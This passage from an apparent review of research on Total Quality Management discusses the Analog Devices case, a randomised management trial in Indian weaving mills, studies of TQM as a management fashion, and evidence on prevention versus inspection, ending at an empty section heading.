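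Raising the markup by 5% between 1988 and 1989 worked much better. The chip in the table would have had a price of about $87 and a profit of about $11, if the company had sold as many chips. In the simulation, operating profit and the share price in 1991 were more than 50% higher than in the original run, and the company avoided layoffs. The benefit would be smaller if customers switched suppliers quickly or competitors could cut their costs faster. In a market with fierce price competition, Analog might not have been able to charge the extra 5% at all.

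Analog could also have put more effort into product development from the start, but Stata said nobody in the company knew how to improve it. Delaying TQM would have been risky, since customers were already demanding better quality. But managers could have foreseen the imbalance, because their own data showed half-lives of under a year in manufacturing and over three years in product development.

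### What happened next, and how far the case generalises

Analog recovered. It bought a competitor, Precision Monolithics, in 1990, and in 1992 it earned $15 million on sales of $567 million. By May 1993 its shares cost about $20, more than three times their lowest price in 1990, while the S&P 500 had risen by about 45%. Employees' morale improved, and a second wave of TQM began, with more attention to product development and other indirect costs. An event study would have counted Analog as a failure of TQM if it ended in 1990, but might not have if it ended in 1993. The award winners that Hendricks and Singhal studied also took years to show an advantage in share returns.

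According to Sterman and colleagues, the model predicted the recovery and the second wave before there was evidence of either. Such a prediction is more impressive than matching past data, which a model with many adjustable parts can do even if some of them are wrong. Nobody had measured employees' commitment, for instance, so the researchers had to choose how strongly fear of layoffs would reduce it. But the economy was also recovering, and a model with a different explanation of the crisis might have predicted better years too.

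The cost figures are the strongest part of the case because they come mostly from Analog's published accounts. The reason prices fell is less certain. Managers said in interviews that they applied a customary markup, but falling prices at competitors could have forced similar cuts.

Sterman and colleagues chose Analog because its results were paradoxical, so the case shows that successful improvement can lead to a financial crisis, but not how often it does. Repenning (1994), in *Modeling the Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality and Productivity Improvement Programs*, tried to generalise the explanation with a simpler model of a manufacturing firm. Such a model can show which conditions would produce the same result, but not how many firms meet them. Layoffs like Analog's don't seem to have been typical of successful programmes, judging by the staff growth at the award winners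 Hendricks and Singhal studied and by Easton and Jarrell's test for downsizing.

Analog's difficulties should be most likely at firms where sales grow slowly, few employees leave voluntarily, prices are tied to production costs and new products take a long time to arrive. Firms often start quality programmes when sales are weak, and employees are less likely to leave when other jobs are scarce. Sterman and colleagues cite a proposal by two writers on industrial relations that firms guarantee jobs in return for productivity growth of 6% a year. If a firm's sales grow by 2% a year and 2% of its staff leave each year, it could not keep that promise for long without taking customers from its competitors.

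## A randomised trial in Indian weaving mills

Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and three other economists sent consultants to cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai and randomly chose which firms got months of help and which got only advice. They could therefore compare real factories, whereas Sterman and colleagues needed a computer model to estimate what Analog Devices would have earned without TQM. *Does Management Matter?* (2013) reports the first results: productivity rose by 17% in the first year at the firms that got months of help. When most of the team went back in 2017, those firms' mills had dropped about half of the new practices but were still better managed than the mills that had got only advice.

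### What random assignment adds

Matching can't remove a selection effect that comes from the owners' plans. In a randomised trial, a lottery determines which firms get the programme, so those plans don't influence the choice. The two groups should then be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, the programme is the likely cause.

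A trial's results can also include the firms that give up. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) compared firms by the group they were randomly assigned to, regardless of how many of the practices they still used. A mill that abandoned all of them after a month would still have counted in its group's average and lowered it. The studies of award winners and adopters mostly miss such firms.

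But the lottery balances the groups only on average, and this trial was small. It covered 28 plants at 17 firms, so the smaller group had at most eight firms. If 4 of 16 firms have just hired an excellent manager and a lottery divides the 16 into two groups of eight, the four will split evenly only 43% of the time. About 8% of the time, all four will land in the same group.

Bloom and colleagues therefore added permutation tests to the usual statistics in their follow-up. Such a test reassigns the firms to the two groups in many ways and counts how often a difference as large as the real one appears. If it rarely does, chance is a poor explanation for the real difference. The method works in small samples, but it can't make the estimates precise. Bloom and colleagues warn that sampling noise could affect all their results.

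### The mills before the trial

The firms were large by Indian standards, averaging about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales. They were 20 years old on average, and each belonged to a family whose members held all the director posts. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the factory floors were often dirty and disorganised, and many stores of yarn and spare parts had no formal system. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were frequent, and the mills checked and mended the cloth after weaving. This work took up an average of 19% of the factory workforce, or about 50 people in a mill with 270 workers.

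This is close to the situation Deming criticised, though most of the mills did keep records. Before the trial, 93% of the plants in the treatment group wrote down their quality defects, usually on paper. Only 29% monitored the defects daily or by type, and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them.

The owners could have started doing this at any time, and it would have cost little. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* tentatively suggests that they hadn't because they lacked information. Many had heard of simple practices such as measuring defects but did not believe they would raise profits. They often hadn't heard of less common ones, such as daily factory meetings. Competition had not driven badly managed mills out of business. *Does Management Matter?* attributes this to limits on managers' time, which seem to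 have kept the better firms from expanding and taking business from the worse ones.

### What the consultants did

The researchers hired a leading international consulting firm to work with the mills at no charge to them. The consultants first spent a month at every plant, including the control plants, studying how it was run and recommending changes. They then stayed at the treatment plants for another four months to put the recommendations into practice. The consultants continued to collect data from both groups until November 2011 and gave the plants a little advice in return.

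The consultants drew their recommendations from a list of 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories, covering factory operations, quality control, inventory, human resources, and sales and orders. In quality control, they wanted each plant to record defects by type, monitor them every day, hold a daily meeting about them, and display written procedures for the quality supervisors. In factory operations, they wanted plants to maintain looms before they broke down, track machine downtime, and post each loom's and weaver's daily efficiency on the wall.

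Sorting defects by type matters because different defects have different causes. If a mill knows only that 40 pieces of cloth needed mending yesterday, it can do little except mend them. If it knows that 30 of them had oil stains and that most came from two looms, it can send a mechanic. (These numbers are invented.)

Many directors were sceptical at first, so the consultants often began with the easiest changes to quality and inventory in one part of a factory, and introduced the harder ones once the directors had seen results. By August 2010 the treatment plants had adopted an additional 38% of the practices on the list. The control plants, which had received only the diagnosis and the recommendations, had adopted an additional 12%. More than 100 other plants around Mumbai did not change their practices on average between 2008 and 2011, so the short diagnosis probably had some effect. If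 so, the measured difference between the treatment and control plants understates the effect of the whole programme.

### Defects, output and profit

Output at the treatment firms rose by 9.4% relative to the control firms. The mills scrapped less cloth because they had fewer defects, and regular maintenance, breakdown records and cleaner floors kept their looms running more of the time. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to all inputs combined, rose by 16.6%. The mills therefore made 9.4% more cloth with about 6% less input (1.094 divided by 1.166 is about 0.94). They held less inventory and needed less labour for mending.

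The trial is better evidence for the first links in TQM's chain of effects than company accounts are, because the researchers could see that defects fell, and with them scrap and mending. But fewer breakdowns and smaller stocks also contributed to the gain, so better quality accounts for only part of it.

The mills did less mending, but Bloom and colleagues don't describe any mill that stopped checking its finished cloth. A mill could hardly have stopped, because somebody has to look at the cloth to record its defects by type, and the mills now used those records to prevent defects.

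Bloom and colleagues estimate that the changes raised profit by about $325,000 a year per plant, roughly doubling it. This figure is less reliable than the one for output because they calculated it from the improvements in production rather than taking it from the mills' accounts. A firm paying for the consultants would also have to deduct their fees.

The mills were probably better able than Analog to keep the gain. Most other mills around Mumbai were still run as before, so nothing forced the improved ones to pass their savings on to customers.

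### What was left nine years after the start

In January 2017 the researchers contacted all 17 firms again, and all agreed to take part. One treatment firm was closing because its owner had died. The table shows what share of the 38 practices the trial plants used, on average.

| Plants | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40% of their original gain and the control plants about two thirds of theirs. Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in the journal version of the follow-up, say that the treatment plants dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The net loss was smaller, at 40%, because these plants also added a few practices after 2011.

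After adjusting for the plants' starting scores, the researchers estimated that the treatment raised the use of the practices by 20.6 percentage points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017. But in the table's simple averages, the gap narrowed from 20 points to 14. With so few plants, it is safer to conclude that a substantial gap remained than that it stayed constant.

Every treatment plant used more of the practices in 2011 than in 2008, but fewer in 2017 than in 2011. This counts against the hope, central to TQM, that a firm which learns to measure and improve its processes will keep improving them by itself. Still, the practices lasted longer than many consultants would have expected. The conventional wisdom at one global consulting firm was that such changes last about three years. Before the visits, the seven members of the research and consulting team wrote down their forecasts, and on average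 they expected lower scores than they found.

The consulting firm that introduced the practices also scored the plants on them, so the consultants were to some extent judging their own work. They recorded whether a plant used each particular practice, which left less room for generosity than a survey about a company's culture would, but independent assessors would still have been better.

### Which practices survived

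Plants never dropped 14 of the 38 practices once they had adopted them. Three of these had been new to ten or more plants: recording defects by type, preventive maintenance, and a system for identifying and disposing of old stock. These three were closely tied to the mills' quick improvements in quality and inventory during the trial.

The plants were most likely to drop wall displays and practices that needed a manager's attention every day, such as monitoring defects and meeting to discuss them. The displays included written procedures for weaving and for quality supervisors, and charts of each weaver's efficiency. Very few firms had used them before the trial. Firms continued to monitor machine downtime and meet with the production team every day. Managers may have kept these routines because a stopped loom reduces output immediately, whereas a defect can usually be mended later.

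So the mills still knew what kinds of defects they had, but many no longer looked at the figures every day. This may have been sensible. Once a mill has removed the common causes of oil stains, managers may have little to discuss at a daily meeting about defects, and checking the records weekly could be enough. Or the mills may have been returning to their old habit of recording defects without acting on them. The follow-up did not measure defects, so we can't tell which.

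Directors and plant managers attributed well over half of the practices dropped at the treatment plants to the arrival of a new plant manager. The data support this explanation, which matters because a manager who has left is easy to blame. Treatment plants that changed managers dropped significantly more practices than those that didn't, and there was no such pattern at the control plants. Across all the plants, directors also dropped practices because other business took up their time or because they had decided that a practice wasn't worth having.

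Many firms had other plants where the consultants had never worked, and these provide some of the best evidence that the owners valued the changes. Executives in the treatment firms copied the new practices to these plants themselves. By 2017 the plants used 47% of the listed practices, about as many as the plants that had received the help. Treatment firms also hired more consultants in later years than control firms did, and they adopted better marketing practices, which had not been part of the trial.

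### Productivity in the long run

In 2017 the researchers had money for only two months of the consultants' time, and the firms were reluctant to share financial data, so they could not measure total factor productivity again, and there is no estimate of later profits. Instead, the researchers counted looms and employees. A worker spends much of the day dealing with looms that have stopped, so a mill whose looms rarely stop can assign more looms to each worker.

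By 2017 looms per employee had risen 51% more at the treatment firms than at the control firms. The treatment firms had about 16% more looms and 23% fewer employees, relative to the control firms. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the change in looms per employee was. Fewer defects could reduce employment, because a mill needs fewer menders, but the evidence on jobs is too weak to show that this happened.

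Bloom and colleagues used a survey of 113 textile firms around Mumbai to convert the gain in looms per worker into a gain in output per worker of about 35%. The conversion assumes that the relationship between the two measures in the surveyed firms also holds in the treated ones, where some of the extra looms might be slower or stand idle. The result is close to the 31% gain after ten years that Giorcelli (2017) found for Italian firms whose managers went on training trips to the United States in the 1950s. She compared them with firms that had applied for the trips but did not go. This accounts for firms' willingness to apply, but the trips were not assigned at random.

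### Lighter help for smaller firms

Shorter programmes in smaller firms have done less well. Karlan and colleagues (2015) and Higuchi and colleagues (2016) studied light consulting in firms smaller than the Indian mills. Bloom and colleagues report that both groups of firms gradually dropped the practices over the next three years.

The size of the firm and the amount of help both differ from the Indian trial, so either could explain the contrast. The control plants give some reason to think the amount of help matters. They were as large as the treatment plants but had received only a month's diagnosis. Their gain was much smaller, and they lost a larger share of it. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the practices support one another. A mill can't set sensible stock levels, for example, until it records every delivery and use of yarn, so a plant that adopts only a few practices may get little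 from them and give them up. They add that the difference between the groups could be noise.

### A package of practices in badly organised firms

The consultants did not call their programme TQM, and quality control was only one of its five areas. Like TQM, the programme relied on measurement and on improving the process. It focused much less on customers, and neither supplier relations nor the kind of employee teams that Rosett and Rosett studied were a prominent part of it. Because the treatment plants received help with all the practices, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the quality practices. Researchers could find out by giving some mills only the quality practices and others only the inventory practices, but they would need far more than 17 firms.

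The mills' starting point also limits what other firms can expect. Firms as badly organised as these mills can gain a lot from simple records and regular maintenance. American manufacturers that considered TQM in the 1980s usually had these basics already, so their average gain could have been much smaller.

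## TQM as a management fashion

The Indian mill owners changed their practices because consultants came to their factories and helped them for free. Large American companies in the 1980s and 1990s may have adopted TQM partly because companies they admired already had it. A management fashion is a technique that spreads because many people believe it is progressive, whether or not it works. Researchers who study TQM as a fashion ask what firms and their managers gain from being associated with it, apart from any effect on defects or costs. If they gain a lot, TQM's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

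### Who supplies management fashions

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) starts from the premise that investors, employees and others expect managers to use the most efficient means to important goals and to find better means over time. Often nobody can tell which technique is the most efficient, so managers have to appear to meet these expectations, which they can do by adopting a technique that other people believe is both efficient and new. No technique stays new for long, so there is a steady demand for replacements.

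Consulting firms, management gurus, the business press and business schools compete to meet this demand. Managers probably invent most of the techniques, though people often credit Deming with inventing TQM. The suppliers pick a few techniques, write the case for them and publicise it. They have to persuade managers that their firms have a serious problem and that the new technique solves it better than older techniques do.

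The evidence in such a case can range from careful research to a single success story. In Abrahamson's caricature of the weakest kind, Japanese firms used quality circles during Japan's economic miracle, so American firms that introduce them will have a miracle too. The same reasoning would justify copying anything else Japanese firms did in those years.

Academics also take part in this market. In 1994 the *Academy of Management Review* published a special issue on total quality, in which Dean and Bowen warned that "we risk losing our credibility as management theorists by ignoring TQ". That is a good reason to study TQM, but it has no bearing on whether TQM works. Abrahamson thinks scholars should get involved earlier, so they can test techniques before thousands of firms adopt them.

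### Why managers want them

Managers take up fashionable techniques partly for psychological reasons. They like to stand out a little without seeming odd, and a technique that a few respected firms already use lets them do both. Managers whose firms are doing badly may hope for a quick cure. Techniques also signal status, so once less well-regarded firms copy the well-regarded ones, the well-regarded firms need something newer to set themselves apart.

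Abrahamson rejects the comparison of management techniques to hemlines, because managers also look for techniques when something has changed and their firm is falling short. Customers may have become more demanding, a recession may have begun, or workers may be close to a strike. Some problems also have no permanent solution. A firm that centralises gains control but stifles its divisions, so after a few years it decentralises, loses control and starts to think about centralising again. A fashion can therefore help many managers learn about a real problem at the same time, provided the technique they adopt does something about it.

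The article does not test its nine propositions about fashions, and the two kinds of reason would be hard to separate using the history of TQM. Japanese competition frustrated American managers, which should have made them receptive to miracle cures, and it also exposed a real gap in quality and cost, as at Xerox. TQM would be expected to spread in the 1980s under either explanation.

### The rise and fall of quality circles

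In a quality circle, workers meet to discuss how to improve the quality of what they make. Abrahamson counted the articles about quality circles in a large database of business publications. The number grew rapidly in the early 1980s, started to fall after 1983 and had returned to its earlier level by 1986. He also measured the International Association of Quality Circles' annual volume of papers, and its thickness rose and fell in a similar way.

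Many large American firms adopted quality circles in the early 1980s and dropped them within a few years. Nearly a third of American organisations with more than 500 employees reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982, and Lawler and Mohrman estimated that 90% of the Fortune 500 had adopted them in the same period. A survey by Castorina and Wood, published in 1988, indicated that over 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that had adopted quality circles in the 1980s had abandoned them by 1987.

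The surveys are more informative than the article counts, because journalists may stop writing about a technique either when firms give it up or when it becomes too ordinary to be news. Journalists rarely write about double-entry bookkeeping, for example, though every large company uses it.

Abrahamson gives no such counts for TQM, but he describes quality circles as a forerunner of the wider total quality movement. By 1996 he was writing about the hundreds of firms and government bodies that were "reengineering", a newer technique. The TQM label therefore had competition within about ten years of the Baldrige Award's creation, but this doesn't show how many firms had dropped the practices they had learned from TQM.

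### What the press wrote about 100 large companies

Barry Staw, who ran the experiments on how success changes people's memories of their group, later measured what firms gain from a management fashion. In *What Bandwagons Bring*, Staw and Epstein (2000) studied the 100 largest American industrial companies for which they could find data on reputation or executive pay. They searched newspapers and magazines for articles that mentioned one of these companies together with a phrase such as "total quality", "work teams" or "employee empowerment".

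They turned the counts into two measures. Exposure was the number of these articles relative to the firm's size. Focus was their share of all articles about the firm, so a company couldn't raise it just by getting more press coverage. In 1994, on average, about 1.4% of the articles about a firm also mentioned total quality, quality assurance or quality circles, compared with 0.3% for teams and 0.4% for empowerment, so quality was still by far the most prominent of the three.

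Journalists may write about programmes that hardly exist, so Staw and Epstein also checked which of the companies were among Easton and Jarrell's 108 adopters, and found 36. This check was much stricter than a newspaper search, because Easton had been a senior examiner for the Baldrige Award and had questioned a manager at each firm in depth. Firms that had carried out TQM got more coverage for it, but the correlations were only a little above 0.4.

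| Outcome in 1995 | Firms that the press linked to the techniques | Firms that had carried out TQM |
|---|---|---|
| Financial performance | Lower (focus measure) | No significant difference |
| Change in financial performance | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Change in reputation | Higher | Higher |
| Change in chief executive's salary and bonus | Higher | Higher |
| Chief executive's long-term pay | No significant difference | No significant difference |

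### No measurable gain in profit

Staw and Epstein measured financial performance by combining return on assets, return on equity and return on sales. Firms with more coverage of quality in 1994 performed worse in 1995. A firm one standard deviation above average in coverage performed about a quarter of a standard deviation below comparable firms. But when they used coverage from 1990, 1991 or 1992 and controlled for each firm's performance in that year, they found no significant link. The negative result may arise because firms in trouble start quality programmes, as Xerox did, and talk about them.

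The result for the 36 firms that had carried out TQM is more important, because it comes from real programmes. Their performance improved slightly more than that of the other firms between 1991 and 1995, but the difference was smaller than its margin of error. The estimate is compatible with anything from a loss of about a fifth of a standard deviation to a gain of about half of one. If the standard deviation of ROA among such companies were 5 percentage points, an invented but plausible figure, the true effect could be anything from a loss of 1 point to a gain of nearly 3. The largest gain in that range would be about the size of the one Corbett and colleagues found at certified firms.

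The starting year is also a problem. Staw and Epstein chose 1991 because it was the last year in which any of the firms began TQM. Most had begun in the late 1980s, so the 1991 figures already include any gains from their first years. Easton and Jarrell made the same judgements about which firms had TQM, but measured from when each firm began and found gains. Their sample also included 72 adopters outside this group of very large companies, and among award winners the smaller firms gained most.

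Staw and Epstein acknowledge that data on single plants, or on defects and downtime, might have been more favourable to TQM. They also cite Cole (1999), who concluded that TQM had contributed to an unmistakable improvement in the quality of American products. The quality gap with Japanese products had narrowed, and so had the differences among American carmakers and among American chipmakers. If rival firms improved together, the benefit may have gone to their customers.

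### More admiration and higher pay

The gains in reputation were much clearer. Each year, *Fortune* magazine asks about 11,000 executives, directors and financial analysts to rate companies in industries they know. The average firm in the study scored 6.67. Between 1991 and 1995, the scores of firms that had carried out TQM rose by about 0.35 points (40% of a standard deviation) more than those of other firms, after allowing for size and financial performance.

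Press exposure was also followed by a better reputation, even when Staw and Epstein controlled for whether firms had carried out TQM. The results for focus are weaker. Staw and Epstein tested only for gains in reputation, which is more lenient than the test they used for financial performance, and two of the three long-term results for focus would have failed the stricter test. The results for exposure and for actual TQM programmes would have passed it.

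The executives and analysts rated firms associated with the techniques higher on innovation and quality of management, but not on financial soundness, use of assets or value as a long-term investment. The association seems to have influenced them mainly where they had little hard information, which is also where the halo effect is strongest.

Some of the admiration may have been deserved. A firm that really improved its products and its treatment of employees should have a better reputation, even if competition kept its profits where they were. The separate effect of press exposure is harder to defend this way. But the check on TQM programmes showed only whether a firm had one, so the firms with more coverage could have had more thorough programmes.

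Chief executives' salary and bonus averaged about $2.2 million in 1995, and rose more at firms with higher exposure in earlier years and at firms that had carried out TQM. Financial performance had little effect on their pay. Staw and Epstein tested whether boards were rewarding the improvement in the company's reputation, and found little sign of it. They suggest that directors took the techniques as a sign of an up-to-date, professional leader. They found no effect on long-term pay such as share options, and only after seeing this did they suggest the explanation that firms usually tie such pay to results.

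A chief executive could therefore benefit from TQM even if the shareholders did not. But Staw and Epstein say their data can't show whether managers adopted it to gain admiration and pay or received them by accident.

### Hospitals that copied the standard form

Westphal, Gulati and Shortell (1997), in *Customization or Conformity?*, followed American hospitals over time and looked at how they used TQM as well as whether they had it. Hospitals that adopted TQM early tended to fit it to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the form that had become standard, and what they gained was legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accepted them as properly run. Westphal and colleagues measured legitimacy by the ratings of a national accreditation body.

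Early and later adopters could get different results even though both call what they do TQM. An early adopter might start with a particular problem, such as test results that reach the ward too late, and choose methods that help to solve it. A later adopter might copy the committees and courses of other hospitals, whether or not it has the problems they were meant to solve, which will make it look more familiar to an accreditor than the early adopter.

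Hospitals are an extreme case because, as Staw and Epstein point out, a hospital that loses its accreditation is in serious trouble, so it has much less choice about following accepted practice than a manufacturer does. Hospitals that adopt TQM early may also differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers who would have found savings with or without TQM.

### Early and late award winners in Spain

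Spanish award winners show a similar pattern in a less regulated setting. *TQM and Performance* (Corredor and Goñi, 2010) compared 80 Spanish firms that won national or regional quality awards between 1997 and 2003 with 720 other firms, nine for each winner, of similar size in the same industry. Across seven financial measures, including ROA, return on sales and value added per employee, it found no significant effect for the winners as a whole in the year before the award, the year of the award or the year after.

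They then divided the winners by date. Firms that won between 1997 and 2000 improved on five of the seven measures in the year after the award, while those that won between 2001 and 2003 improved on none. The early winners had not been ahead of similar firms before they won, which makes it less likely that the judges had just picked the most profitable firms.

This is suggestive, but it comes from 42 tests (seven measures, three points in time and two groups of winners), and about two of them should look significant by luck alone. Five did, but the five measures overlap, so one good year could raise profit relative to assets, sales and number of employees together. The date of an award is also only a rough guide to when a firm adopted TQM.

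If the pattern is real, it has at least two possible causes. Corredor and Goñi think that late adopters imitated successful firms without adapting the system to their own circumstances, much as the later hospitals did. But every winner had to earn a set number of points from expert judges, so the late winners' programmes must have had some substance, unless the judges had become less strict. Alternatively, the late winners' programmes may have been as good as the early winners', but their competitors had caught up, so TQM no longer gave them an advantage.

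### How success stories outran practice

Managers considering TQM mostly learn about it from other people's accounts. *The Rhetoric and Reality of Total Quality Management* (Zbaracki, 1998) describes how managers inside firms hear success stories, build their own programmes around them, then pass on their own successes and leave out most of the rest. Even if nobody lies, this selective reporting means that talk about TQM gets further ahead of the use of its technical methods.

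Suppose a company sets up 20 improvement teams, of which four solve their problem, six make a little progress and ten achieve nothing. The company sends the best four to a conference, where managers from other firms see only successes. Those managers go home expecting a success rate far higher than the actual one in five. When their own programmes do less well than they expected, they too have a few successes to present. The teams in the Quality Cup had come through a similar selection.

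Easton and Jarrell's search for adopters suggests how often firms talked about TQM without seriously practising it. Staw and Epstein report that Easton and Jarrell looked through annual reports, lists of executives and news of quality awards, and approached 207 firms that seemed to have TQM. Fourteen declined to take part. Of the remaining 193, 17 had no TQM system, and Easton and Jarrell rejected 53 more after interviewing a manager, because the firm's efforts were inadequate. So 70 of the 193 firms, more than a third, appeared from the outside to practise TQM but did not do so seriously.

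### Whether a fashionable technique can also work

Defenders of TQM can accept nearly all of this, because a technique can be both fashionable and effective. The reasons people adopt it don't determine what it does. Abrahamson's theory allows for this, and Staw and Epstein say explicitly that a firm may benefit from a practice it adopted for appearances.

The fashion research does undermine some of the evidence that people used to give for TQM. The number of firms that adopted it, the admiration they received and the success stories they told would have looked much the same if it had done nothing for quality or profit. Testing whether it works requires studies that measure results in firms that actually carried it out. Among the fashion studies, Staw and Epstein's comparison of the 36 firms is the most direct attempt to do that for profit. It is too imprecise, and starts too late, to count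 for much against Easton and Jarrell's larger study, which also found better results in more advanced programmes.

Defenders also argue that TQM works as well as ever where firms take it seriously, but that firms adopting it for the sake of appearances dilute the average result. The later hospitals and the firms that do the minimum for an ISO 9000 certificate fit this argument. But if serious programmes raise ROA by 2 points and 70 of every 193 firms have no serious programme, the average gain is still about 1.3 points. Easton and Jarrell had also already removed the weak programmes from their list, so dilution can't explain the missing gain in profit at the 36 firms.

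### What outlived the label

A company can drop the name of a programme and keep its methods. Several years after most large companies had given up quality circles, workers at the Gary steel plant found out why carmakers were rejecting their steel. They did essentially what a quality circle does, but by then people called it TQM.

David and Strang (2006), in *When Fashion Is Fleeting*, studied the consultants who sold TQM. Consultants with a background in subjects such as psychology were prominent while TQM was gaining popularity, and those with a background in statistics and quality control were more prominent during its decline. This suggests that some firms kept paying for the technical part of TQM after its popularity faded. The finding doesn't show how many firms did so or what they gained.

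A practice can survive without working. More than a million organisations hold ISO 9001 certificates, but many of them need one to keep their customers. Staw and Epstein note that a practice can last for as long as social approval makes up for disappointing results. Survival is therefore most convincing as evidence when the practice brings no approval. In the Indian mills, plants that began to record defects by type never stopped, although no customer required it and it wasn't labelled TQM. They did drop many of the wall charts, which were the part a visitor would have noticed.

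## What the studies say about inspection itself

The Indian mills moved towards prevention, as Deming advised in his third point, but kept inspecting their cloth. Nothing suggests that the firms in the other studies stopped inspecting either. The evidence that TQM improved performance therefore comes from firms that combined prevention with inspection, so it doesn't show what would happen if a firm stopped inspecting.

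### A package that included inspection

Researchers who compare TQM firms with other firms measure the combined effect of TQM's practices. To isolate the effect of inspection, they would need two groups of firms that worked equally hard on prevention but inspected different amounts of their output. None of the firm-level studies had such groups. If a programme adds 2 points to ROA, prevention might have added 3 points while cuts in inspection subtracted 1, or prevention and better inspection might have added 1 point each, and the accounts would look the same in both cases.

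Neither the award criteria nor the standards required firms to stop inspecting. Quality assurance was one of the seven categories in the original Baldrige framework. In editions from the 2000s, applicants had to explain how they minimised the cost of inspections and tests, which implies that they still did some. ISO 9001 requires checks. Its 1994 edition had a clause on inspection and testing that covered incoming materials, work in progress and finished goods. The 2015 edition has separate clauses on monitoring and measurement and on the release of products. Under the release clause, a firm normally has to verify that a product meets its requirements before the customer gets it.

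Corbett and colleagues expected part of the saving from certification to come from firms catching defects earlier, which is a benefit of better inspection. The idea that prevention and inspection belong together is older than TQM. A handbook chapter from Western Electric, the telephone equipment maker where Shewhart developed the control chart, describes how regular checks on a process prevent defects and lower costs. It then says that a firm also needs proper inspection of the product to get satisfactory quality at the lowest cost.

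Analog Devices depended on testing throughout its programme. At the start, about 740,000 of every million chips it made were bad, but only about 130 of those reached customers. Defects in shipped chips later fell much more steeply than the share of chips that failed. Better testing may have contributed a good deal to that, unless the faults that reached customers were different in kind from those testing usually caught.

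| Evidence | What counted as TQM | What the researchers measured | Does it isolate inspection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Award winners (Hendricks and Singhal) | A quality award | Operating income, sales, costs, share returns | No. Judges assessed the whole programme |
| Adopters (Easton and Jarrell) | Nine criteria, checked in interviews | Accounting results, share returns | No. Preventing defects was part of one criterion |
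| Surveys of managers | Managers' ratings of their firms' practices | Mostly managers' ratings of performance | No. They separate practices such as training and benchmarking |
| Certified firms (Corbett and colleagues) | A first ISO 9000 certificate | ROA, costs, sales | No. Certified firms had to inspect |
| Analog Devices (Sterman and colleagues) | One company's programme | Defects, yield, prices, profit | No. The company went on testing its chips |
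| Indian mills (Bloom and colleagues) | Help with 38 management practices | Defects, output, productivity | No. The mills got help with the whole list |
| Large American companies (Staw and Epstein) | Press coverage, or a place among Easton and Jarrell's adopters | Profit, reputation, executive pay | No. They recorded only whether a firm had a programme |

### Air-conditioner plants in the United States and Japan

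David Garvin of Harvard Business School examined the question more directly by comparing factories that made the same product. In 1981 and 1982 he visited almost all the American plants that made room air conditioners, and also went to Japan. The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan enters as quality competitor in hot US air-conditioner market* reported his results in 1983. The median American manufacturer had 63.5 defects per 100 units on the assembly line, compared with less than one for the median Japanese manufacturer. In the first year of warranty, American customers called for service almost 17 times as often as Japanese customers.

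An executive at Emerson Quiet Kool, one of the American manufacturers, objected that companies define defects differently, and that his own company counted paint dots and crooked labels. This difference can't explain much of the gap. More than 98% of the American defects would have to be trivial to bring 63.5 down to one, and customers don't usually call for service over a crooked label.

The gap was much smaller in service calls than in defects on the assembly line. American plants may therefore have found and repaired many of their defects before shipping the units, though not nearly enough to close the gap. The comparison is rough because one American figure is a median and the other an average, and because customers also call about faults the factory didn't cause.

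Garvin found that the assembly lines had similar layouts and attributed the Japanese lead to "doing the little things right". The Japanese plants reviewed their defect data every day, while the best American company did so ten times a month. Detailed reports from Japanese repair staff reached the factory in a week to a month, but American reports were vague and took between a month and a year. Most Japanese line supervisors thought the top priority was quality, while most American ones thought it was the production schedule.

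Like the Indian mills, the Japanese plants had to keep looking for defects to have data to review. But they made more use of what they found than the American plants did. Belding, an American manufacturer, told the newspaper that it used to collect and file its data on rejected units, and now reviewed the data daily.

Flower (1990), who interviewed Garvin for a healthcare magazine, reports that exhaustive testing did not guarantee higher quality in Garvin's study, whereas the length of production runs and the way a factory handled layoffs made a big difference. This supports Deming less than it seems to. A plant with a bad process has more reason to test everything, so heavy testing and poor quality can occur together even if the testing helps. Similarly, hospitals with more intensive-care beds may have more deaths because they treat sicker patients. To isolate the effect of testing, Garvin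 would have needed plants with equally good processes but different amounts of testing, and the industry probably had too few plants for that comparison.

### Whether prevention lowers the cost of failures

Accountants' records of quality costs allow a more direct test, because they list prevention, inspection and failures separately. *An Empirical Examination of Dynamic Quality-Based Learning Models* (Ittner, Nagar and Rajan, 2001) used defect rates and quality costs from twelve plants of one Fortune 500 company to compare two theories of how a plant improves. The first is that it learns only by reacting to failures, and the second is that it learns by investing in prevention before failures happen and by gaining production experience. The data fit the second theory better. Corbett and colleagues summarise the result as showing that spending on prevention lowers the later cost of failures.

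This is good evidence for the prevention part of Deming's argument. All twelve plants belonged to the same company, so differences between firms in accounting rules or top management can't have produced the result. For the same reason, the result may not apply to other companies. The benefit varied between types of prevention spending, so a manager can't assume that any given training course will pay for itself.

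Ittner and colleagues also found that past spending on failures reduced later failure costs, because it gave the plants a chance to learn to handle failures more efficiently. Plants can only learn from failures they know about, and inspection can reveal a defect in a product that a customer would have thrown away without complaining. The finding is a reason not to treat spending on failures as pure waste, though it doesn't show that inspection is worth its cost.

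An earlier study, Ittner (1996), *Exploratory evidence on the behavior of quality costs*, covered more companies, following 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies over time. Most units kept reducing their failure costs while their reported spending on prevention and inspection stayed the same or fell. This contradicts the traditional assumption that a firm has to keep spending more on prevention and inspection to get fewer failures. It doesn't show that the units could have stopped inspecting, since spending that stays the same or falls a little still pays for inspectors. Companies that record these costs probably also take quality more seriously than most.

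A study of pulp and paper mills, summarised by Management And Accounting Web, found that higher spending on prevention or inspection went with lower costs from external failures, which are the defects customers find. The study suggests that a mill with poor quality could greatly reduce these failures at relatively low cost. But inspection alone could produce this result. When an inspector stops a bad roll of paper at the mill, it becomes an internal failure rather than an external one, so the customer is better off even though the mill makes as many bad rolls as before.

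### Deming's cost rule

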